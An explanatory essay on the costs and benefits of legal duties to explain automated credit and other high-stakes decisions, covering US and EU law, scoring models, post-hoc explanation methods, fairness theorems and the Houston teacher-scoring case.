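# The costs and benefits of legal duties to explain high-stakes automated decisions

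## What the law requires to be explained, and how credit is scored

An explanation mandate is a legal duty to tell an affected person, or a regulator, why an automated system made its decision. Such duties apply to some of the most important decisions that organisations automate, including who gets a loan. The United States has had one for consumer credit since the 1970s. The European Union included a broader one in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and has since passed further laws on credit and artificial intelligence.

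Critics of these duties argue that a lender who must explain every refusal will settle for a simpler model, which predicts default less well and treats disadvantaged groups worse. Defenders answer that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that a good model need not be opaque. Consumer credit offers a long record for testing both claims. Much of the argument depends on how lenders score people, which a single application can illustrate.

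### From application to letter

Suppose Dana asks a US bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank gets her credit report, and a scoring model turns the report into a number that ranks her against other borrowers by risk of default. The best-known US scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

The bank turns the score into a decision by setting cutoffs. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that a non-profit research centre drew up with large US banks, gives an example in which the bank automatically approves applicants who score 700 or above, refuses those below 600, and looks more closely at everyone in between. Dana scores 570, so the bank refuses her. It must then send her an adverse-action notice, which US law requires when a creditor refuses someone credit or worsens their terms. The notice must give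 the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that were the main grounds for the decision.

How easily the bank can find those reasons depends on the kind of model it uses. The plainest kind is a points-based scorecard, which awards points for each item on the applicant's record and adds them up. Dana's might look like this:

| Item on Dana's record | Her points | Average applicant's points | Difference |
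|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | 220 | 200 | +20 |
| 85% of her card limits in use | 105 | 165 | −60 |
| Oldest account two years old | 115 | 150 | −35 |
| One other recent credit application | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 570 | 645 | −75 |

The last column supplies the reasons. Heavy card use cost her 60 points and a short credit history cost her 35. (Comparison with the average applicant is one of the methods that US regulators accept.)

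Lenders commonly derive such points from a logistic regression, a statistical formula that estimates the probability of default. With the same four variables it might read:

z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2.0 × (share of card limits in use) − 0.1 × (years of credit history) + 0.2 × (recent applications)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

For Dana, z is −3.0 + 0 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −1.3, which gives a probability of about 21%. If the average applicant has half a missed payment, uses 35% of their card limits, and has nine years of history and one recent application, their z is −2.6, which gives a probability of about 7%. Compared with that applicant, Dana's card use adds 1.0 to z, the short history adds 0.7, and the clean payment record subtracts 0.4, for a total difference of 1.3.

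The split is clean because each variable has the same effect on z for everybody. Increasing card use by ten percentage points adds 0.2 to z, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.22, whether the applicant's oldest account is two years old or twenty. A model is called interpretable when, like this one, its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. The reasons are still less clear-cut than they look because, as FinRegLab points out, developers often choose one or two of several overlapping measures of card limits without knowing exactly what risk each one captures.

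The uniform effect is also the method's weakness, since real risk is less regular. A recent missed payment may be a much weaker warning on a rarely used card than on one in constant use. People who use a moderate share of their credit may be safer than both those who are close to their limits and those who hardly borrow. Developers can build separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower, but according to FinRegLab most such models have fewer than a dozen segments.

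Machine-learning methods search for these patterns automatically. A decision tree, the building block of one popular family, sorts applicants by a series of splits and gives everyone in the same final group the same score. Here is a tree with two splits:

| | Oldest account three years or more | Oldest account under three years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70% of card limits in use | 680 | 680 |
| 70% or more in use | 620 | 560 |

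Dana's score is 560, in the bottom right corner of the table. Her short history lowered it by 60 points because her card use was heavy. If her card use had been light, her short history would not have lowered her score at all, so the table contains no fixed penalty for a short history that the bank could copy into a letter.

A single small decision tree is easy to explain because anyone can state its whole rule in a sentence. Boosted trees are harder to explain. The program builds one tree, fits a second to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, then adds up all the outputs. XGBoost, a widely used version, can generate thousands of trees. When they draw on hundreds of variables, nobody can directly follow how the model arrives at one person's score, which makes it a black-box model.

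The difference between interpretable and black-box models is one of degree. A lender can make a complex model easier to interpret by limiting the depth of its decision trees or the number of inputs, or by requiring that more missed payments never improve a score. FinRegLab reports that most lenders combine such constraints with separate tools that analyse the finished model.

### Explaining a model after the fact

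Those tools produce post-hoc explanations: accounts of a model's output from a separate method, applied after training. Two forms dominate in credit.

The first is feature attribution, which divides a score among the variables that went into it. The usual method uses the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. On the small tree, Dana scores 560, which is 120 points less than a reference applicant with light card use and a long history, who scores 680. The method changes the reference applicant into Dana one variable at a time. If card use changes first, the score falls from 680 to 620, and the short history then takes it to 560, so each variable accounts for 60 points. If the history changes first, the score stays at 680, and card use then accounts for all 120 points. The Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders, which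 gives 90 points for card use and 30 for the short history.

For a model with n variables, the value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the model's average output when the variables in S take the applicant's values and the rest take values from a reference group. Twenty variables already yield more than a million combinations, so lenders generally rely on software such as the open-source library SHAP to estimate the result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, work through a larger case. A model with an average score of 650 gives an applicant, Alice, 720. Her income contributes +30, her lack of late payments +25, her low debt relative to income +20 and her long history +10, while a newly opened account contributes −10 and high card use −5. The contributions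 sum to exactly the 70-point gap.

This breakdown depends on whom the bank compares Dana with. If the bank instead chooses someone with heavy card use and a long history, who therefore scores 620, it attributes the whole 60-point gap to her short history and none of it to her card use, even though neither Dana nor the model has changed. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could use this choice to hide the influence of a sensitive characteristic, or could give a misleading explanation unintentionally.

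A Shapley value is also a poor guide to what a person should do next. It attributes 30 of Dana's lost points to her short history, yet her score would rise by 60 if she waited until her oldest account was three years old and changed nothing else. If she paid down her cards first, waiting would not raise her score any further.

Counterfactual explanations, the other common form, address that question directly. They identify small changes to the applicant's record that would have produced a different outcome. Dana could either bring her card use below 70% of her limits, which would raise her score to 680, or wait for the account to age, which would raise it to 620. Either change would take her out of automatic refusal but not into automatic approval. DiCE, a widely used program, searches for several such changes at once, balancing how small they are against how much they differ from one another.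 In Bauer and colleagues' example, an applicant with a score of 640 could pass 700 by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, by cutting his card use from 85% to 30%, or by having fewer new accounts and a longer history. With this form of explanation, the lender has discretion over which changes to show. It could present those that put the burden on the applicant and leave out one that would expose an unlawful pattern.

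It therefore matters how faithful a post-hoc explanation is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did. Some early lenders fitted a simple model to a complex model's outputs and explained the simple one instead. FinRegLab now rejects this practice as too inaccurate for notices. There is also no settled way to test for faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender that calls its explanation faithful has therefore already chosen what counts as faithful.

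### Measuring accuracy and unequal outcomes

The usual measure of a credit model's accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, among five past borrowers, three repaid and had scores of 720, 660 and 610, while two defaulted and had scores of 640 and 560. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The model ordered five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, because it rated the defaulter with 640 as safer than the repayer with 610. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

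A common measure of fairness between groups is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a bank approves 42 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.70. If the bank then lowers its cutoff and approves 56 and 70, the ratio rises to 0.80. The AUC does not change, because it measures only how accurately the model ranks applicants, while the ratio also depends on the cutoff.

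A bank can produce such a gap without using race. Disparate impact is a worse average outcome for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. Scoring applicants on the length of their credit history may well have this effect. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and FinRegLab notes that low-income people, younger adults and households of colour make up a disproportionate share of them. Lenders call people thin-file borrowers when their credit record is too short for a standard score to be reliable.

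In US law, disparate impact has also been a ground of liability. On the traditional reading, a lender could defend a neutral rule with unequal effects only if the rule met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the main credit rules, withdrew that reading in a new rule in April 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The new rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office. Two civil-society groups sued to overturn it in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents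 them. Some state laws still recognise disparate impact. The changes did not affect the duty to give reasons.

### Three duties that differ

Debates about "the right to an explanation" tend to run together three obligations with different audiences and different content.

| What is owed | Who must explain | To whom | How fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision (US credit law) | The creditor | The applicant, in general within 30 days | A few specific factors, without how or why they counted |
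| Information about the logic involved (GDPR) | The organisation that controls the personal data | The person whose data it is | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Understanding of the model (US bank guidance) | The bank, chiefly if it has over $30 billion in assets | Its supervisors, and its own reviewers | Design, assumptions, limits and test results for the model as a whole |

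Dana's letter comes under the first. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires the creditor to state its principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see why it matters, as with the age of her car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The sample letter for scored applications, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lists four, including "type of occupation". Dana's bank could give only "proportion of card limits in use" and "length of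 credit history", without telling her how far she fell short or how much debt to repay.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second set of disclosures when the decision drew on a credit report. The creditor must name the agency that supplied the report and, if it used a credit score, give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires, because they explain only the score, and the creditor may have had other reasons for the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that the FCRA also requires notices in insurance and employment.

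The GDPR regulates the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that other laws authorise, and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a way to contest the decision (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). The duty to explain is in Article 15, which requires the organisation to supply, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions (DPO Centre, *Article 15*). The European Court of Justice interpreted that phrase for credit scores in *Case C-203/22* (2025).

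The European duty can fall on a scoring company that never dealt with the applicant as a customer. But it is narrower than the American duty in that it guarantees the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, whereas a US creditor must give reasons even when a loan officer decided by judgement alone. Newer EU laws partly address this difference. Bauer and colleagues point to the Consumer Credit Directive, which lets a borrower request a clear explanation of an assessment that involved automated processing, and to Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system.

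Bank supervision, by contrast, aims to stop bad models from causing losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking agencies, describes how a bank should document, test and challenge its models. It does not require the bank to explain why it turned down Dana in particular. The guidance is also not strictly a legal duty, because it is not enforceable in itself, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

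None of the three explicitly bans complex models. The CFPB lets creditors choose among methods for selecting reasons, and the GDPR provisions do not mention types of model. The Federal Reserve treats complexity as a source of risk, but it presents interpretability measures as only one way to check that a model is sound. The duties do, however, make complex models more work to use. With the scorecard, Dana's bank could read her reasons off a column of differences. With boosted trees, it has to choose an attribution method and a reference group, test the results for faithfulness, and be ready to defend all of this to an examiner. If explanation mandates push lenders towards simpler models, they do so through this extra work and through legal caution.

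## The case that explanation duties make decisions less accurate and less fair

Critics of explanation mandates start from that extra work and legal caution. Their argument has four parts:

1. The law obliges a lender to explain its decisions.
2. The lender therefore chooses a simpler model than it otherwise would.
3. The simpler model predicts default less well.
4. The extra errors fall hardest on groups that are already worse off.

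The argument that explanation duties make lending decisions less accurate and less fair depends on lenders simplifying their models to comply, and on the simpler models predicting less accurately. A lender that can explain a complex model well enough to satisfy the law has no reason to simplify it, and if a simple model predicts just as well, nobody loses a loan because of the switch.

In a law-review article, *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) criticize both ways of meeting a duty to explain. They dismiss post-hoc explanations as "fool's gold", so in their view a lender gains little by attaching one to a black-box model. The alternative is an interpretable model, which they say may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They argue this from principle and do not measure it. Credit data would be needed to show how often lenders simplify their models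 and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

The last step has a more formal basis. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) set out to prove that simplifying a model makes it both less accurate and less fair, however one weighs the two.

### What the theorems say

Their model covers anyone who ranks applicants and accepts the top fraction r, such as a lender, an employer or a college. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, x, and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true quality, which for a lender would be the chance of repayment. Two people with the same features have the same f whichever group they belong to, so being in D does not itself make anyone a worse risk.

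Disadvantage enters through the features. Let μ(x, A) be the share of the population that has features x and belongs to A, and μ(x, D) the share that has them and belongs to D. The disadvantage condition is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D).

In other words, the better the profile, the higher the ratio of A to D among the people who have it.

A simple function sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average f. Each cell must contain all the applicants who match on certain features, whatever their other features, and at least one cell must mix people of different true quality. Models that drop some variables and short decision trees both fit this definition. Dana's two-split tree, for example, treats everyone with heavy card use and a short history alike, regardless of the rest of their record.

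Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a function by two numbers. Efficiency is the average f of the people it accepts, and equity is the share of those people who come from D. One function strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both numbers at every acceptance rate, and better on both at some rate. They also make a technical assumption that rules out exact ties between averages, which tiny changes to the numbers in any example would satisfy. They then prove two results:

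- Every simple function can be strictly improved.
- If a function mixes people of different quality and ignores group membership, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity.

### Why dropping a variable makes group membership useful

To illustrate the result about group membership, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and only their savings affect whether they repay.

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Chance of repaying |
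|---|---|---|---|
| High savers | 600 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Low savers | 150 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 0.84 on average |

The disadvantage condition holds because majority applicants outnumber minority applicants six to one among high savers, but the two groups are equal in number among low savers. A lender that can see savings gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, since a high saver repays with probability 0.9 in either group.

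Now suppose the lender drops savings, perhaps to have fewer variables to explain. Everyone falls into one cell with an average of 0.84. In the majority, 80% are high savers, so the group's average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. In the minority, 40% are high savers, so the average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. Group membership now helps predict repayment, but only because the lender stopped looking at savings. A lender that cared only about repayment would now want to rank the majority first. It would rate a minority applicant with high savings at 0.78 and a majority applicant with low savings at 0.86, even though the minority applicant is more likely to repay.

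A lender can be even more tempted to use group membership when it may look at very few variables. In an example by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an applicant is a good risk if they have at least two of three traits. Each trait is found in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, the groups are equal in size, and the lender accepts half of all applicants. If the lender can check only one trait, 91% of the people it accepts will be good risks, compared with 97% if it checks their group instead, even though group membership itself has no effect on risk.

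There is some evidence that human decision-makers react this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records relied more on race.

### The improved function may be unlawful

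The claim that every simple function can be improved on both counts may be an argument against any rule that favours simple models, depending on what the improved function looks like. Suppose the lender in the example has money for 100 loans and picks at random among applicants its model ranks equally.

| How the lender ranks applicants | Expected repayments | Loans to minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
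| Everyone equal (savings dropped) | 84 | 25 |
| By group alone, majority first | 86 | 0 |
| By savings alone | 90 | about 14 |
| Minority high savers first, then everyone else | 90 | 100 |

The last row is the improvement that the theorem guarantees. It produces more repayments and more loans to minority applicants than the simple rule, and still does as the lender makes more loans. At 500 loans, it yields about 423 repayments, compared with 420 under the simple rule, and about 167 loans to minority applicants, compared with 125. But it does this by ranking minority high savers ahead of majority applicants with identical savings. If the groups are racial, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to do that.

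The general proof works the same way. A simple function that ignores group membership, the only kind a lender could lawfully start from, has at least one cell that mixes better and worse applicants from both groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the best applicants from D out of that cell and move them up the ranking, leaving equally good applicants from A where they were. In the general case they move only a small slice of those D applicants, so two identical people, even from the same group, can get different scores, which a lender would find hard to explain in an adverse-action notice.

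The lender's lawful option is to restore the variable it dropped. In the example, that raises repayments from 84 to 90 but cuts loans to minority applicants from 25 to about 14. No rule that ignores group membership can increase both numbers here, because any set of applicants with a higher average repayment rate contains more high savers and therefore fewer minority applicants. With more than two types of applicant, such a rule sometimes exists, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

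Kleinberg and Mullainathan note the same effect in an example where a fully qualified applicant needs two traits. In the advantaged group, 90% have the first trait and 80% have the second, compared with 10% and 20% in an equally large disadvantaged group. If an institution checks both traits and accepts only people who have both, 2.7% of those it accepts are disadvantaged. If it checks only the first trait and accepts the same number of people, that share rises to 10%, but about a quarter of those accepted lack the second trait. They call the intuition that simpler rules are fairer "misleading", because a third rule, which also uses group membership, does better than the one-trait rule on both the qualifications of those accepted and the share who are disadvantaged.

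They defend using group membership in their proof on three grounds. It repairs a harm that simplification caused. In many settings the groups are not legally protected, and a college may openly favour applicants from poor areas. Lawmakers should also know the drawbacks of banning its use. These points are fair but carry less weight in lending, where the groups that fair-lending law aims to protect are mostly the ones it forbids lenders to score on.

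The policy conclusion therefore changes. The theorem does not show that a lender freed from its duty to explain, but still bound by discrimination law, would treat disadvantaged groups better as well as predict more accurately. It supports relaxing the ban on using group membership at least as much as it supports relaxing the duty to explain. (The economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess also oppose holding lenders to simple models, but on the ground that regulators have better ways to check complex ones.)

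Two parts of the critics' case survive. The first concerns creditworthy individuals whom a simple model does not distinguish from the rest of their group. When the lender adds savings back to the model, a minority high saver's chance of getting one of the 100 loans rises from 10% to about 14%, while a minority low saver's falls from 10% to zero. The minority gets fewer loans, but its most creditworthy members do better. Whether this is fairer depends on whether fairness means a group's share of loans, which is how Kleinberg and Mullainathan define equity, or the treatment of its members who would repay.

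Lenders also have an incentive to find substitutes for group membership. If a model lacks savings data, the law stops the lender from adding race, but the lender may find that a neutral variable such as postcode improves predictions for the same reason race would. Disparate-impact liability used to discourage this. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act now does so only if the lender chose the variable in order to discriminate.

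### Whether the assumptions fit credit

A group can be worse off on average and still not meet the disadvantage condition. In a counterexample from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, average quality is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D, and the model drops one of two features. Among people who have the remaining feature, the average is 0.72 in A and 0.825 in D. Among people who lack it, the average is 0.047 in A and 0.050 in D. Group D's average is lower overall but higher at each level of the feature the model still uses, so a lender that added group membership would favour D. This simple function also cannot be strictly improved if it already uses group membership. A minority could be in this position in real credit data if its members had weaker visible records but were safer than others with the same record.

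The theorems do not cover points-based scorecards, the most familiar interpretable model in lending. A scorecard computes a weighted sum and can give almost every applicant a different score, so it does not sort people into cells. The average quality of people with a given score also need not match what the score predicts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear scores as an open question. A scorecard that leaves out savings may still cause the harm in the example above, but the proof does not show that it does.

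Kleinberg and Mullainathan also compare the simple function with one that matches f exactly. A lender has to estimate f from past loans, and the more finely it divides applicants, the fewer past borrowers it has for each estimate. For a small group with few past loans, extra detail may add more error than information. They acknowledge that machine-learning methods commonly stop splitting a tree for this reason. The gain from complexity is therefore smaller in practice than in theory, and it could be smallest for the groups that the argument is about.

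### Full explanation can weaken competition

An explanation mandate might also do harm by changing how firms compete, even if it makes no model less accurate. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) models two rival firms and a policymaker who wants to maximise consumer surplus, which is what customers gain beyond the price they pay. In some cases, a mandate for full explanations leaves both firms and consumers worse off. Flexible policies do better in the model than either full transparency or no regulation. A university announcement of the results (Davis, *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*) uses insurance as the setting and suggests that firms that explain less may offer better products instead.

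The same researchers set out the mechanics of a related model in a preprint, *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022). There the policymaker maximises total welfare, which includes the firms' profits. A customer who buys from firm i gets a benefit of

u = V + θqᵢ − pᵢ − t(1 − ξᵢ)|x − eᵢ|

where V is the basic value of the product, qᵢ its quality, pᵢ its price and θ how much the customer cares about quality. The last term is the cost of a poor explanation. Customers differ in the kind of explanation that suits them, x, and firms in the kind they offer, eᵢ. The level of explanation, ξᵢ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for full, and t is how much a poor fit bothers people.

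Full explanation makes the last term disappear, which looks like a pure gain for customers. But that term is also what gives each firm some customers who prefer its explanations and will pay a little more to get them. Take the case where the firms' methods are as different as possible and customers choose mainly on explanations. If quality costs a firm βq², it follows from these assumptions that each firm charges t(1 − ξ) and earns

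t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β).

With t and β both set to 1, each firm earns about 0.49 if neither explains anything and about 0.04 at an explanation level of 0.9. Above a level of about 0.986, both would lose money and leave the market, so customers would lose both the product and the explanation.

This result is not an argument against all mandates, because Mohammadi and colleagues find in the preprint that a mandate generally produces at least as much total welfare as a voluntary scheme if the policymaker sets the right level of explanation, which is often less than full. US law already requires much less than full explanation, since an adverse-action notice counts as only a partial explanation in their model. The warning therefore applies more to proposals for fuller disclosure than to current US law.

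The preprint's assumptions also fit lending poorly. In its model, every customer buys from one of the two firms, whereas adverse-action notices mostly go to people who did not get the loan. These people see the explanation only after choosing where to apply, so it can do little to attract them to one lender over another. Explanations in the model cost nothing to produce and are beneficial only because customers like them, which leaves out their use in correcting errors or exposing discrimination.

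In the preprint, Mohammadi and colleagues contradict the critics' main argument by assuming that a firm can explain more without losing accuracy. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the supposed trade-off a myth. A critic who uses this version of the model to show that mandates weaken competition therefore cannot also use it to show that mandates reduce predictive accuracy.

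### Applicants can game a rule they know

People may also use an explanation to game a model, changing the behaviour it measures without changing the outcome it tries to predict. Gaming has been expensive in public programmes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that officials in Colombia learned the formula for benefit eligibility and then manipulated eligibility by an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

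In their model, a rule pays an applicant β for each extra unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by Δ units costs the applicant ½cΔ². The most profitable change is Δ = β/c, so people shift most on behaviours that the rule rewards heavily and that are easy to change. If everyone faced the same cost c, everyone would shift by the same amount and the rule would predict as well as before. Predictions get worse because people differ in their ability to game the rule. In the Kenyan data described below, someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

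Lenders usually respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and re-estimating them from time to time. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly this approach can perform, a standard rule's average squared error was 0.27 before people reacted to the rule and 3,961 afterwards. Re-estimating the rule on all the accumulated data reduced the error to 1.96, but only after a thousand rounds. A rule that accounted for gaming from the start had an error of 1.94.

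The researchers then ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones, as many lending apps there do. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app offered cash rewards, such as up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it classified the user as a high earner. In some weeks participants learned only what the app was predicting, and in others they saw the exact formula, with a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn.

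The standard formula for income paid 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The researchers had already found that people who are paid to change their behaviour change their texting far more readily than their calling. They estimated that the standard formula would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. Their gaming-resistant formula cut the penalty on texts to 0.107 cents. The typical prediction error across three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity) was as follows.

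| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Gaming-resistant formula | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by no more than 8% across all three targets, because a policymaker who had to disclose could switch from the standard formula, whose error was $4.00 when secret, to the manipulation-resistant one, whose error was $4.31 when disclosed. For income alone, the increase is 13%. But the resistant formula was also slightly more accurate than the standard one when both were secret, with an error of $3.80. Compared with that, disclosure raises error across the three targets by about 13%.

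These percentages come from small samples, and participants' behaviour was erratic. Each cell of the table covers between 216 and 252 weeks of individual phone use. People who were told only to act like high earners made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses the same findings to question models in which every applicant calculates perfectly how to respond. The formulas were also weak predictors, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

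An adverse-action notice discloses much less than the experiment did. It names factors but gives Dana no weights and no calculator. Unlike the Kenyans who had to guess, she learns which way to change those factors, but she doesn't learn by how much. The experiment measured the harm from publishing a whole formula, and naming a few factors probably does less harm.

The harm from disclosure also depends on whether the change Dana makes is gaming. Björkegren and colleagues exclude behaviours that themselves affect the outcome. If Dana pays down her cards, she owes less and has probably become a safer borrower, so the explanation has helped the lender too. If she persuades the card company to raise her limit, her score improves though she owes as much as before. Conventional credit records contain many behaviours that make borrowers safer, such as paying bills on time. Phone records contain few,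 because sending fewer texts does not help anyone repay a loan. Disclosure is therefore likely to do the most harm where lenders score people on such indirect signals, as they often do for borrowers with little credit history.

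## The case that people are owed reasons they can act on and challenge

Defenders of explanation mandates think the duty exists to help applicants change their behaviour after reading their letters, which people worried about gaming see as a risk. The philosopher Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It covers telling rule-makers what one needs, planning around the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for their mistakes.

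Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no greater burden than people could reasonably accept. The interest is strongest where some people hold power over others who cannot realistically opt out, so it is stronger for someone who needs a mortgage than for someone who wants a shop's loyalty card.

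### Respect, correction and discipline

Defenders give three grounds for the duty, and they do not all call for the same kind of explanation.

One argument for giving people reasons is that it shows respect. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge, so he has no chance to answer it. Giving someone reasons treats them as a person who might have a reply. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, accept that explanations have this value in themselves. They cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may tolerate an outcome they dislike if they think the process was fair. But they doubt that respect can settle much in practice, because it gives little guidance on what an explanation should contain or how much accuracy to give up for it. Tyler's finding is also a problem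 for defenders of a duty to explain, because a courteous letter might lead people to accept a decision they should challenge.

Reasons also have practical uses. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, wanted explanations so that they could fix wrong data, prepare appeals and manage their money differently. Vredenburgh argues that planning and challenging need different information. To plan, Dana needs to know the bank's rules and what tends to make people repay. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know the rule and why the bank thinks that rule is appropriate.

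The case of Kyle Behm illustrates the second need. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, all of which required personality tests, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that the score was worth disputing. They would have needed the employer to explain what the test was meant to measure and why that mattered for the job.

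An adverse-action notice contains nothing of that kind. At best, it tells Dana how to do better next time. Selbst and Barocas object to stopping there, because such advice leaves the rules unquestioned and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people who were turned down.

The third ground is that a duty to give reasons may discipline lenders even if no applicant reads the letter. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that in 1976 the US Senate expected that having to explain decisions would discourage creditors from discriminating. It also cites an officer at one creditor, who argued that the requirement makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable publicly disclosing the variables they use. This is testimony from inside the industry, and it doesn't show how often developers have decided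 that they would be uncomfortable doing so.

Discipline also depends on somebody being able to tell a bad reason from a good one. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. If an employer disclosed a hiring rule based on this finding, applicants still would not know whether browser choice indicated something relevant, such as initiative, or was a proxy for something unlawful to consider. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people would not have guessed, and explanations of those patterns are therefore the hardest to judge.

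### What secrecy hid in Houston and Idaho

Statutes require banks to give reasons. US public bodies can also owe reasons under the Constitution, because the Due Process Clause bars government from taking someone's property, which can include a job or a benefit, without a fair procedure. *Challenging the Machine*, a report from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, stresses that the Supreme Court requires notice that people can understand. In two court cases, public bodies had relied on formulas that the people affected could not see.

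The Houston school district rated teachers partly with software called EVAAS, which estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test scores compared with expected progress. Teachers with low EVAAS scores could lose their jobs. The vendor, SAS Institute, treated the calculations as a trade secret. When the teachers' union sued, its expert got limited access to the code but could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a teacher's score wrong, but it would not promptly correct the error because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

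In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected a separate claim that the scoring method was too irrational to be constitutional. The two sides settled later that year without establishing whether the scores were right, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of the scores as long as they could not be verified.

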